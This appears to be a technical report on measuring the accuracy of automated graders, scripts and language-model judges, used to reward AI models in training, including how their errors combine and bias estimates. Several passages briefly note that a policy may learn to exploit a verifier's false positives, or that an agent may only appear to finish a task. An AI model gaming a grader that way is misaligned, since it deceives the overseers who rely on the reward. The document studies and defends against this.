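SCI-Verifier has an advantage on SCI-VerifyBench because its training data came from the same process as the benchmark. CompassVerifier has a similar advantage on VerifierBench, where it scores two points below GPT-5, compared with seven points below on SCI-VerifyBench. SCI-Verifier scores above GPT-5 on both benchmarks, but its lead on VerifierBench is better evidence of its ability because it doesn't have the same advantage there.

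Scores from different papers aren't comparable even on the same benchmark. On VerifyBench-Hard, Qwen2.5-72B scored 62.4% in Yan and colleagues' test, 78.5% in Liu and colleagues' and 85.2% in Zheng and colleagues'. The prompt seems to account for much of the difference. When Liu and colleagues switched to the VerifyBench prompt, their result fell close to Yan and colleagues'. Their F1 scores imply that the model's false-positive rate was about 14% with their own prompt and 36% with the VerifyBench prompt, while recall stayed near 60%. The VerifyBench prompt includes instructions to ignore units, symbols and rounding, which may have made the model more lenient.

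### Benchmarks that label single criteria

GPT-4o scored only 56% on the harder part of *RubricEval*. Judges did better when they assessed one criterion at a time than when they assessed a whole checklist at once, and better still when they reasoned explicitly. But GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the benchmark consists of short chat exchanges, so these results are weak evidence about how today's judges handle professional work.

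The research reports in RuVerBench average about 7,000 tokens. Its coding items average about 49,000, because the judge has to read the agent's entire run, including tool calls, failed attempts and repairs. Peng and colleagues took criteria that humans had written or checked for earlier benchmarks and removed the roughly 6% that were ambiguous or impossible to verify. A hired team and an internal group independently labeled every item. They agreed on 90.4% of items, with a kappa of 0.81, and then resolved their disagreements on the rest.

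*Balanced accuracy* is the average of recall and one minus the false-positive rate, which again equals (1 + J) / 2. Unlike plain accuracy, it doesn't reward a judge for favoring the more common class. Peng and colleagues calculated it for each category of criterion, then averaged the results.

| Balanced accuracy | Research reports | Coding runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
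| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Human labelers | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judge in each domain did about as well as the human labelers. The comparison slightly favors the humans, since the final labels are partly based on their own. It also covers only criteria that passed the filter, so it leaves out vague criteria, which are common in practice.

The judges were weaker on some criteria than their averages suggest. On coding runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8% on criteria about planning but only 72.1% on criteria about tool use. The judges also differed in strictness. GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements on coding runs, which fits its many false negatives on Jang and colleagues' phone tasks, but on research reports it accepted partial reasoning and near matches. Claude Opus 4.7 was permissive on coding runs and strict about facts and formatting in reports.

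The three leading judges made largely different mistakes, with their sets of errors overlapping by an average of 16% on reports and 21% on coding runs. If overlap means the errors two judges share as a percentage of all the errors either one makes, then each judge shares about 28% of its errors with another on reports and 34% on coding runs. Independent errors would overlap much less at these error rates, but a panel of three can still outvote many individual mistakes. At least for clear criteria, this result is more favorable to panels than the overlap found between AI peer reviewers.

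Peng and colleagues tested common ways of running a judge on a fifth of the benchmark. Every tested model did worse on coding runs when one call covered four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. Repeated votes from the same judge helped, but most of the gain came from the first three to five. A stricter prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding runs by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. The subset has only about 170 coding items, so differences of a few points are unreliable.

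### Runs of computer-use agents

CUAVerifierBench has separate labels for the agent's work and the outcome, as described earlier. In-house experts labeled 140 runs, and outside annotators labeled the other 106, whose blind and informed labels were also described earlier. The 246 runs all come from one agent, Fara-7B, and the benchmark is less than a fifth the size of AgentRewardBench.

Rosset and colleagues built a judge, the Universal Verifier, and compared it with two judges from existing web-agent benchmarks, WebVoyager and WebJudge. The Universal Verifier writes a rubric from the task alone, rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion, and examines the most relevant ones before deciding. The table shows the false-positive and false-negative rates for outcomes, in that order.

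| Verifier | Underlying model | In-house set | Outside set |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45%, 24% | 60%, 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10%, 44% | 28%, 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22%, 33% | 40%, 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7%, 57% | 26%, 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1%, 32% | 8%, 31% |

Giving the older judges a newer model reduced false positives but increased false negatives. WebJudge's J fell from 0.45 to 0.36 on one set and from 0.48 to 0.45 on the other, so the newer model made it stricter but no better at telling success from failure. The Universal Verifier had the highest J on both sets, 0.67 and 0.61. Since the comparison uses the same underlying model, the Universal Verifier's lead probably comes from how it gathers evidence.

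The in-house results are probably optimistic. The designer revised the Universal Verifier over 32 experiments and measured its kappa on the in-house set each time, so that set is closer to training data than to a test. The outside set is a fairer test, but only about 18 of its 106 runs succeeded, judging by the published accuracies. The 95% interval for the false-negative rate of 31% therefore runs from roughly 15% to 54%.

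### Whether benchmark scores predict training results

Yan and colleagues tested whether a verifier with a higher score is a better source of rewards. They trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on a large set of mathematics problems using GRPO, with 16 responses per problem. They repeated the training with five verifiers and measured the policy's accuracy on three mathematics tests.

| Verifier used for rewards | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
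|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% |
| Math-Verify | 67.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% |

The two judges that scored 92% or more improved the policy substantially. The weaker judges in the test had scored 61% and 81%. Yan and colleagues report that weaker judges may even leave a policy worse than it started, and attribute this to wrong rewards.

These numbers don't establish a threshold. No judge scored between 81% and 92%, and the experiment used only one policy, trained on one kind of problem. The judges also differed in more than accuracy. A judge that scores 81% because it accepts too many answers could have a different effect from one that scores 81% because it rejects too many, and the experiment didn't separate the two.

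The overall score also averages over answer types that hardly matter for this training. Math-Verify ranks far below Qwen3-1.7B overall but scores slightly higher on numerical answers (85.6% versus 83.2%). Evaluators predicting training results should therefore use the benchmark score for the kind of answer the policy will produce.

In a second experiment, a mathematics model wrote 64 solutions to each problem, a verifier filtered them, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the accepted ones. Filtering with gpt-oss-20b gave better results on three tests than filtering with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had scored 73% on VerifyBench. The policy could not adapt to the verifier, so the experiment isolates the effect of ordinary wrong verdicts.

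Liu and colleagues found a similar relationship in their GRPO experiments, where training with CompassVerifier produced stronger policies than training with Math-Verify or general models. Neither benchmark can show whether a policy will learn to exploit a verifier, because the responses come from models that were not being trained against that verifier. Yan and colleagues list this as a limitation.

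### Outputs that need both a checker and a judge

None of these benchmarks scores a checker and a judge separately and together on the same semi-verifiable outputs. The original VerifyBench comes closest, since Math-Verify and more than 20 judges graded the same 2,000 responses. But they all checked whether the response matched the reference, whereas the tram script and the tram judge check different things. The published results also give each verifier's accuracy but not how often two of them err on the same response.

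Li and colleagues recommend combining verifiers, with a lenient general model to screen responses first and a strict specialized one to check those that pass. They didn't test this arrangement. A response has to pass both stages, so the pair's recall can't exceed that of the stricter verifier. Their figures suggest that with xVerify-8B as the second stage, the pair would reject at least 44% of correct answers in mathematics.

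The benchmarks also exclude much of what makes professional work hard to grade. Yan and colleagues left out proofs, Liu and colleagues open-ended problems and numerical answers with debatable tolerances, and Peng and colleagues ambiguous criteria. These exclusions make the labels more reliable, but most of them would also have removed a tram report, which combines a number with a debatable tolerance and a method that only an expert can assess.

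A benchmark for hybrid graders would need verdicts from both parts of the grader on every report, and the separate expert labels described earlier. If its designers selected disputed reports more often than others, they would also need to publish each report's chance of selection so that users could reweight the results.

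## How the two parts' errors combine

A hybrid grader's error rates depend on the error rates of its checker and judge, and on how often both err on the same outputs. Two graders whose parts have identical error rates can therefore accept very different numbers of wrong reports.

### Joint error rates

A hybrid grader usually requires either that both parts accept an output, as with the tram reports, or that at least one does, as when Zheng and Hsu gave a language model the answers that their script had rejected. A weighted score of two yes-or-no verdicts produces the same rules. With equal weights, a pass mark of 0.7 requires both parts to accept, and a pass mark of 0.5 requires only one.

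Let f₁ and f₂ be the false-positive rates of the checker and the judge, and let r₁ and r₂ be their recalls. When both must accept an output, the joint false-positive rate is f₁ multiplied by the share of the checker's false positives that the judge also accepts. If the two parts err independently, that share is f₂ and the joint rate is f₁f₂. Otherwise, the joint rate is f₁f₂ + c_w, where c_w is the covariance between the two parts' acceptances over wrong outputs. The corresponding covariance over right outputs is c_r.

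| | Both must accept | Either may accept |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | f₁f₂ + c_w | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ − c_w |
| Recall | r₁r₂ + c_r | r₁ + r₂ − r₁r₂ − c_r |

Medical researchers use the same formulas for pairs of diagnostic tests, as in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of a sheep disease. The formulas need a separate covariance for each true class because any two competent verifiers often agree just by accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Only agreement beyond that, among outputs with the same true label, affects the joint rates.

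Suppose 600 of a model's tram reports are wrong, and the checker accepts 10% of them while the judge accepts 20%. The grader accepts a report only if both parts do. If their errors are independent, the grader accepts 0.10 × 0.20 × 600 = 12 wrong reports. If the judge instead accepts 60% of the 60 wrong reports that pass the checker, the grader accepts 36, three times as many, even though the judge still accepts 120 of the 600 overall. On wrong reports, the covariance between the two parts' acceptances is then 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.33.

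The table also includes the extreme case, in which the judge accepts every wrong report that the checker accepts. In every case, the table assumes that the checker and the judge err independently on right reports.

| Rule | Judge accepts, of the 60 wrong reports that pass the checker | False positives | False negatives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | – | 60 | 40 | 86% |
| Judge alone | – | 120 | 20 | 76% |
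| Both must accept | 12 (independent) | 12 | 58 | 97% |
| Both must accept | 36 | 36 | 58 | 90% |
| Both must accept | 60 | 60 | 58 | 85% |
| Either may accept | 12 (independent) | 168 | 2 | 70% |
| Either may accept | 36 | 144 | 2 | 73% |
| Either may accept | 60 | 120 | 2 | 77% |

Dependence between the two parts' errors lowers the grader's false positives when either part may accept a report and raises them when both must. Under the first rule, a wrong report that both accept counts once instead of twice, so raising the overlap from 12 to 36 lowers the false positives from 168 to 144. Under the second, even a judge with a Youden's J of 0.75 can make the grader worse. In the extreme case, the judge catches none of the checker's false positives and rejects 18 right reports that the checker had accepted, so precision is slightly lower than with the checker alone. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues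 (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, make the same point about medicine, where requiring two positive tests usually raises precision but may not when the tests are highly correlated.

The two parts' rates limit how large each covariance can be. In this example, anywhere from 0 to 60 wrong reports could pass both parts, while the number of right reports that pass both must be between 340 and 360. Evaluators who assume independence could therefore be badly wrong about the false positives, but only slightly wrong about the false negatives. The same is true of any grader whose parts both have high recall and low false-positive rates.

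Fanshawe and colleagues use real data to show how far off the independence assumption can be. They analyzed a stool test for bowel cancer that 1,309 patients took twice, counting a patient as positive if either result was. The first test detected 9 of 10 cancers and gave a false alarm for 9.9% of patients without cancer. If errors were independent, two such tests should detect 99% of cancers and give false alarms for 18.9% of the other patients. Instead, the second test detected no additional cancers, and 13.6% of the other patients had a false alarm. Ten cancers are too few to estimate sensitivity reliably, but the false-alarm rate is based on 1,299 patients, and the correlation between false alarms on the two tests was 0.48.

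### Why errors coincide, or avoid each other

Diagnostic tests often err together because they measure the same substance, according to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*. A script and a judge can also err together when they rely on the same evidence. If a tram report copies a published estimate of 4.1% and invents an analysis to support it, the script accepts the number, and the judge may find the report convincing partly because the number is plausible. Showing the judge the reference value or the script's verdict would probably make shared errors more common.

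Errors can also coincide less often than chance would predict, because the two parts check different requirements. Suppose 300 of the 600 wrong reports have only a wrong estimate and 300 have only an unsuitable method. The script accepts 5% of wrong estimates and 95% of right ones, and the judge accepts 5% of unsuitable methods and 95% of suitable ones. Each part then has a false-positive rate of 50% against the overall label, and multiplying the two rates predicts 150 false positives. Only about 29 wrong reports pass both parts, because each has a flaw that one of the parts catches 95% of the time.

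In this second example, the errors are independent within each group of 300, and the negative covariance appears only when the groups are pooled. Evaluators who know what is wrong with each report can apply the formulas to each flaw separately. Otherwise they have to count joint errors directly.

### Sampling from all four pairs of verdicts

To count joint errors, evaluators can run both parts on every output, group the outputs by their pair of verdicts, and apply the weighted sampling described earlier to the four groups. The table shows this for the 1,000 tram reports, with 36 shared false positives and 42 labels per group. The labeled counts are what an average sample would contain, rounded to whole reports.

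| Script, judge | Reports | Labeled right | Labeled wrong | Reports per label | Estimated right | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, accept | 378 | 38 | 4 | 9.0 | 342 | 36 |
| Accept, reject | 42 | 18 | 24 | 1.0 | 18 | 24 |
| Reject, accept | 122 | 13 | 29 | 2.9 | 38 | 84 |
| Reject, reject | 458 | 0 | 42 | 10.9 | 0 | 458 |

If both parts must accept a report, the estimated false-positive rate is 36 / 602, or 6%, and the estimated false-negative rate is 56 / 398, or 14%. The true rates are 6% and 14.5%. Without reweighting, the same 168 labels would give a false-positive rate of 4% and a false-negative rate of 45%, because the sample heavily overrepresents reports on which the parts disagree.

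Dividing the labels equally between groups is rarely best. Under the both-must-accept rule, all false positives are in the first group, the reports that both parts accepted. The estimate of 36 false positives in that group rests on four labels, and its 95% interval runs from about 14 to 83. An evaluator who mainly cares about false positives should therefore use most of the experts' time on that group.

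The last group can cause trouble for the opposite reason. It contains only two right reports, and a sample of 42 will usually include neither. If the sample does include one, that report counts as 11 in the estimate. Under the either-may-accept rule, all false negatives are in this group, so that one report would raise the estimated false-negative rate from zero to 2.7%, when the true rate is 0.5%. The simulation study *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives* describes the same problem in biostatistics.

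Evaluators can divide the groups further by anything that helps predict errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) sampled answers for human checking according to the model's stated confidence. That confidence was poorly calibrated, but it separated easy answers from hard ones well enough to estimate the model's overall accuracy with little bias. Poorly chosen groups make such an estimate less precise but don't bias it.

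### When the judge sees only what the checker passed

Judges cost more to run than scripts, so many graders call the judge only for outputs that the script accepts. The grader's verdicts stay the same, but evaluators can then measure the judge only on those outputs. In the tram example, the judge would accept 342 of the 360 right reports it received and 36 of the 60 wrong ones. Its false-positive rate would appear to be 60%, three times the 20% it would have on all 600 wrong reports.

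Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 60% figure measures the judge's performance behind this particular script, and multiplying it by the script's 10% gives the correct joint rate of 6%. It would mislead someone who planned to use the judge alone or later changed the script. A verifier benchmark would report the 20% figure, but multiplying that by 10% gives the joint rate only if the errors are independent. *Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026) has the opposite selection, because a committee of small programs chooses the better of two responses and a language model is called only when the programs abstain or are unsure. The language model's error rate on those cases would be a poor guide to its error rate on ordinary ones.

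A more serious bias arises when the grader's verdict determines which outputs the experts label. Suppose experts review all 378 reports that the grader accepted, because someone intends to use them, and a random tenth of the 622 it rejected. They would find about 342 right and 36 wrong reports among the accepted ones, and 6 right and 56 wrong among the rejected ones. Pooling these labels gives a false-positive rate of 36 / 92, or 39%, and a false-negative rate of 6 / 348, or 2%. The true rates are 6% and 14.5%. The grader looks much more lenient than it is because accepted reports are overrepresented in the labeled sample.

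Medical statisticians call this *verification bias*. It is common in screening, where doctors mainly biopsy people who test positive. Begg and Greenes proposed the usual correction, which assumes that disease is as common among the unlabeled cases with a given test result as among the labeled cases with that result. Here, each labeled rejection stands for ten, which restores the 58 right and 564 wrong reports among the rejections and gives the true rates. The assumption holds if evaluators choose which cases to label at random within each group, but not if experts label the rejections that someone complained about, because those reports are more likely to be right.

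*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to three screening tests for prostate cancer by applying it to each combination of results. The correction raised the estimated specificity of every test. But only one of the 221 participants who tested negative on all three had a biopsy, so applying the method directly assigns that person's result to the other 220. Day and colleagues recommend that studies verify a random share of the people who test negative. Likewise, experts have to label some of the outputs that both the checker and the judge rejected. Otherwise, no statistical method can recover the number of correct outputs among them without further assumptions.

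### Tracing an error to one part

Joint error rates don't show which part to fix. If experts have labeled the estimate, the method and the conclusion separately, evaluators can find out by replacing one part's verdicts with the experts' and counting the errors that remain. For the tram grader, they would first replace the script's verdicts on the estimate, then restore those and replace the judge's verdicts on the method and the conclusion.

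Suppose that, of the 36 false positives, 5 have only a wrong estimate, 20 have only a flaw in the method or conclusion, and 7 have both. The experts rejected the other 4 for printing the sellers' names, which no criterion forbids. Of the 58 false negatives, the script alone rejected 38, the judge alone rejected 18, and both rejected 2.

| Who decides | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
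| Script and judge | 36 | 58 |
| Expert on the estimate, judge on the rest | 24 | 20 |
| Script on the estimate, expert on the rest | 9 | 40 |
| Expert on both | 4 | 0 |

A better judge would remove most of the false positives, and a better script would remove most of the false negatives. The four false positives in the last row result from the missing criterion.

The reductions from correcting each part separately don't add up to the reduction from correcting both. Replacing the script's verdicts removes 12 false positives and replacing the judge's removes 27, but replacing both removes 32 rather than 39, because either replacement alone would reject the 7 reports with both flaws. For false negatives, the separate reductions are 38 and 18, but replacing both removes 58 rather than 56, because two correct reports stay rejected until both parts are corrected. Evaluators should therefore publish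 all four rows and not divide the errors into shares that sum to 100%.

This calculation uses recorded verdicts and needs no new runs, provided the judge graded every report without seeing the script's result. If the judge's prompt includes that result, correcting the script could also change the judge's verdicts, and evaluators would have to run the judge again.

### Agreement between the parts is not accuracy

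A checker and a judge may agree when both are wrong, as may a judge and a panel of models. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) compared a program and a language model as verifiers of phone calls in which an AI agent answers questions about utility bills. Both verifiers received the same evidence for 744 checks, such as whether the agent quoted the right payment. The model gpt-5.6-terra agreed with the program on 99.1% of the checks, and gpt-5.6-luna on 98.9%. When the team reviewed all the disagreements, the language model was right in 7 and the program in 8.

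The program's errors all came from parsing speech, such as confusing a postal code with a quantity, while the language models missed evidence or contradicted themselves. These different weaknesses are a good reason to use both. But the review could find errors only where the verifiers disagreed. Some wrong verdicts the team later found in the benchmark's main run came from call records with missing tool results or events in the wrong order. A program reading the same faulty records would probably have made the same mistakes.

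Treating one part as the standard for the other can be just as misleading. Of the 1,000 tram reports, the judge accepts 500, and the script rejects 122 of those. Using the judge as the standard would therefore give the script a false-negative rate of 24%, when the true rate is 10%.

### Estimating error rates without expert labels

Statisticians use *latent-class* methods to estimate the accuracy of several imperfect tests from the tests' results alone. These methods treat the true label as an unknown and estimate it together with the error rates. The best-known, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, starts with a provisional label for each output, such as the majority verdict. It calculates each verifier's error rates against those labels, uses the error rates to recalculate how likely each output is to be right, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

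The results can determine the error rates only if they supply at least as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. Two verifiers produce four possible pairs of verdicts, whose shares must sum to one, so the data supply three independent numbers. There are five unknowns, namely two error rates for each verifier and the share of right outputs. A third verifier raises both counts to seven. Hui and Walter closed the gap another way, by applying the same two tests to two populations. This gives six independent numbers and six unknowns, since only the share of right outputs differs between the populations. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the method's three assumptions: the populations have different disease rates, each test has the same error rates in both, and the tests err independently given the true state.

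A hybrid grader could apply this to reports from two models. Suppose that the script and the judge from the running example also grade a stronger model, which gets 80% of its reports right, and that their error rates and their overlap on wrong reports stay the same. The table shows the estimates the Hui-Walter method would give with an unlimited number of reports from both models.

| | True value | Hui-Walter estimate |
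|---|---|---|
| Script's false-positive rate | 10% | 4.7% |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 20% | 15% |
| False-positive rate when both must accept | 6% | 0.7% |
| Right reports, first model | 40% | 43.8% |
| Right reports, stronger model | 80% | 81.3% |

The method mistakes some of the shared false positives for right reports, which makes both parts look more accurate. It estimates the joint false-positive rate, the figure that matters most for this grader, at about a ninth of its true value. The data wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the wrong estimates reproduce every pair of verdicts exactly. More reports wouldn't help either. Adding the two covariances would let the model account for shared errors, but it would then have eight unknowns and only six numbers to estimate them from. Researchers who include covariances have to supply the missing information themselves, usually as assumptions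 about plausible values. For two tests in one population, *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* counts seven unknowns against three numbers, so at least four need outside information.

*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found in simulations that wrongly assuming independence biases the estimates, but treating an imperfect test as the truth is much worse. The tram example fits this finding only in part. The Hui-Walter method gets both parts' recall exactly right, because their errors on right reports are independent, but it gets the false positives badly wrong.

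*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) tested latent-class estimates against human labels. Seven open-weight models judged 250 items from Yan and colleagues' VerifyBench and VerifyBench-Hard, ten times each, with three different prompts, which gave 42 combinations of model, prompt and test set. A latent-class model that assumed independent ratings underestimated the sum of the two error rates in all 42, typically by about 31 points. Its 95% intervals for the false-positive rate never contained the value calculated from the human labels.

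Zhang and Martinez then added a parameter for the correlation between ratings of the same item. On VerifyBench, the new intervals contained the true false-positive rate in 19 of 21 cases, but they averaged 53 percentage points wide. An interval that wide, such as 5% to 58%, is nearly useless. The method also requires the judge to accept right outputs more often than wrong ones. That condition failed in seven cases on the harder set, where the judge had no reference answer. The ratings in this study were repeated verdicts from a single model, which are more alike than the verdicts of a script and a judge would be, so the size of the bias doesn't carry over to hybrid graders. The direction of the bias does carry over whenever the parts share errors, as the table above shows.

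### Nine judges, about two votes

Judges from different companies can still make correlated errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, mainly on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as the right answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By the earlier formula for effective sample size, nine judges with that correlation are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation can't raise that number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

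All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, about the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same error rates reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The Dawid-Skene method and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the right answers.

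Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and judging short sentences is very different from grading professional work. But the effective number of votes was also about two when the task was choosing the better of two responses, so the result is probably not peculiar to the sentence task. Nobody has repeated the calculation on semi-verifiable work. The result could be better there, since Peng and colleagues found that leading judges made largely different mistakes on clear criteria.

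Some methods model what the judges have in common. *CARE*, by Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), assumes that judges' scores reflect both an output's true quality and shared biases, such as a preference for long answers, and separates the two statistically. It reduced errors by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining judges. But the scores alone don't show which of the recovered factors is quality. By default, *CARE* chooses the factor that explains the most shared variation, which would be the wrong choice if length strongly swayed every judge. One suggested safeguard is a small set of human ratings.

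A script works differently from a language model judge, so its errors may overlap less with the judge's than a second judge's would. This is a reason to combine a script with a judge, but the overlap still has to be measured.

### Checkers and judges on the same agent runs

Three studies of AI agents have compared different graders with human labels on the same runs, and they rank the graders differently. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 runs of web-browsing agents on five existing benchmarks, and six experts labeled whether each run had succeeded. On a subset labeled by two experts, the experts agreed 89.3% of the time. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) compared a hybrid grader with a judge working alone on 450 hand-labeled runs of agents that use a simulated phone.

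The last two columns of the table follow from precision and recall. They give the errors for every 100 runs that really succeeded.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Successes rejected, per 100 successes | Failures accepted, per 100 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentRewardBench*, rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 44 | 11 |
| *AgentRewardBench*, GPT-4o judge | 69.8% | 83.1% | 17 | 36 |
| *Gaia2*, judge alone | 53% | 83% | 17 | 74 |
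| *Gaia2*, hybrid | 99% | 95% | 5 | 1 |

In *AgentRewardBench*, the rules and the best judge made about the same number of errors, 55 and 53 per 100 successes, but the rules mostly rejected good runs while the judge mostly accepted bad ones. The rules came with the original benchmarks, whose designers had to anticipate every acceptable result. If an agent is asked to find a listing for a phone and make an offer, it might choose a valid listing that the designers didn't anticipate, and the rules would fail it. The judge can recognize an unexpected solution, but it can also accept a run in which the agent only appears to have finished.

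The ranking also varied by benchmark. On basic tasks in office software, the rules had a precision of 100% and the GPT-4o judge 94.6%. On AssistantBench, where agents search the open web, the rules had a precision of 25% and the judge 77.8%, although AssistantBench contributed only 33 tasks.

These results also change how to interpret an earlier test by Pan and colleagues, which compared judges with WebArena's rules. The best judge agreed with the rules 80.6% of the time. If the rules reject many successful runs, the judge must have been right in some of the remaining 19.4% of cases.

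A grader that required both the rules and the GPT-4o judge to accept a run would have a recall between 39% and 56%, depending on how much their false negatives overlap. A grader that required only one of them to accept would have a recall between 83% and 100%, but it would also accept more failed runs. The separate precision and recall figures don't show how many more.

*Gaia2*'s hybrid grader uses its two parts to check different details of a run, rather than having each part judge the whole run. Human annotators first listed the actions each task requires, such as sending a certain message or creating a calendar event. The grader ignores steps in which the agent only reads information and compares the remaining actions with this list. It requires exact matches for rigid details, such as an identification number, and uses a judge with a rubric for flexible ones, such as the wording of a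 message. It also checks that no required action is missing and that dependent actions happened in order and on time.

The published figures imply that about 140 of the 450 runs succeeded. The judge alone accepted about 100 of the 310 failures, and the hybrid accepted one or two. This resembles the earlier example in which each part catches the flaws it is suited to. An exact comparison will catch a wrong identification number that a judge reading a long run can easily overlook. But the improvement could also come from the narrower questions the hybrid's judge answers, or from the rules on order, timing and completeness, which apply to the whole run. Without results for the exact checks alone, the experiment can't show how much the judge contributes. The runs also don't show whether a policy in training would find false positives that didn't occur in them.

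*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that a checker agreed with human graders more often than a judge did. Humans graded 120 runs of agents using desktop software, and the checker and the judge graded the same runs, both using the same checklist for each task. The checker matched the human verdict on 113 runs and the judge on 95. On individual checklist items, agreement with the humans was 97.3% for the checker and 92.2% for the judge. The gap grew from five percentage points on items to 15 on whole runs because one wrong item can reverse the verdict on a run.

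The judge worked from screenshots, and many of its errors involved details that were hard to see in them. An agent might type two words into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighboring ones, or change a setting in a partly hidden panel. In command-line tasks, the evidence may have scrolled off the screen. The checker reads the saved files and the program's internal state, so it isn't affected by what is visible. In *AgentRewardBench*, by contrast, much of the difficulty was deciding whether an unexpected result satisfied the request, and access to internal state would not settle that.

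Two design choices also favored *OpenComputer*'s checker. Wei and colleagues built the benchmark around what programs can verify, and left out 17 tasks that needed visual judgment, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right boxes. They also repaired the checker before the comparison. The checker and a language model disagreed on 159 of 450 practice runs. Wei and colleagues traced 76 of those cases to faults in the checker and fixed 68 of them. Before the repairs, the checker had agreed with the humans on 85.2% of the 120 runs, or about 102, only seven more than the judge. Most of its final lead therefore came from the repairs. *AgentRewardBench* tested the web benchmarks' rules as published, without comparable repairs.

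Repairing a checker in this way corrects only the errors that the language model doesn't share, because shared errors produce no disagreement. In the tram example, the judge disagrees with 24 of the script's 60 false positives. Fixing all 24 would cut the script's false-positive rate from 10% to 6%, but the hybrid grader's joint rate would stay at 6% because the judge was already rejecting those reports. Both parts accept the remaining 36, so experts have to examine reports on which the two agree to find them.

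*OpenComputer*'s totals also don't show how many errors the two parts shared. The checker was wrong on 7 runs and the judge on 25, so both could have been wrong on anywhere from 0 to 7 runs. Fanshawe and colleagues recommend that studies of combined tests publish a table that counts cases by true state and combination of test results. For a hybrid grader, this table has eight counts, from which a reader can calculate the error rates of either part and of any rule for combining them.

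## Which errors do most harm when a model is trained on the grader

Two graders with the same Youden's J can have very different effects on a policy. The difference is modest when their errors are random, and it depends on how hard the tasks are. But false positives that the policy can learn to trigger can ruin the training, even if they are rare at the start.

### Random errors shrink the learning signal by J

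An error is *random* if its chance depends only on whether the output is right or wrong. A grader with random errors rewards a share of right outputs equal to its recall, and a share of wrong ones equal to its false-positive rate. Since J is the difference between those two shares, the expected reward is:

expected reward = false-positive rate + J × (1 for a right output, 0 for a wrong one)

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant first term. A right output then scores J more than a wrong one on average, compared with 1 for a perfect grader. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ, so the average gap in advantage is J/σ for a large group.

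Rad and colleagues used this result to model how p, the share of wrong outputs on a task, changes during training. In the simplest version, with η as the learning rate:

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

Training makes wrong outputs rarer if J is positive and makes the policy worse if J is negative. If J is zero, training causes no systematic change. Progress is slow when p is close to 0 or 1, because the policy's outputs are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, which leaves little contrast between them to learn from.

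To test the model, they trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and flipped the verdicts of a set of unit tests at chosen rates. The table shows the share of 594 validation problems that Qwen2.5-3B solved on its first attempt after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved 12.8%.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
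| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results follow J closely, but the two rows with a J of 0.3 differ. The policy kept 3.2 points of the 8-point gain from perfect verdicts when the grader made only false negatives, and 1.8 points when it made only false positives. Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives are more dangerous. They connect this with a prediction about late training, but under that prediction the share of wrong outputs should eventually fall faster when there are no false negatives, which would make false negatives the more harmful error. The prediction applies to a policy that is nearly always right, and this one solved only about a fifth of the problems.

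### Eight attempts at a hard task and at an easy one

Dividing by the standard deviation is a better explanation. Suppose a policy attempts a task eight times, and one of two graders, each with a J of 0.6, marks the attempts. The strict grader has a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 35%, and the lenient grader has the reverse. The table shows averages over all the verdicts each grader might return.

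| | 1 of 8 right, strict | 1 of 8 right, lenient | 7 of 8 right, strict | 7 of 8 right, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right attempts rewarded | 0.65 | 0.95 | 4.55 | 6.65 |
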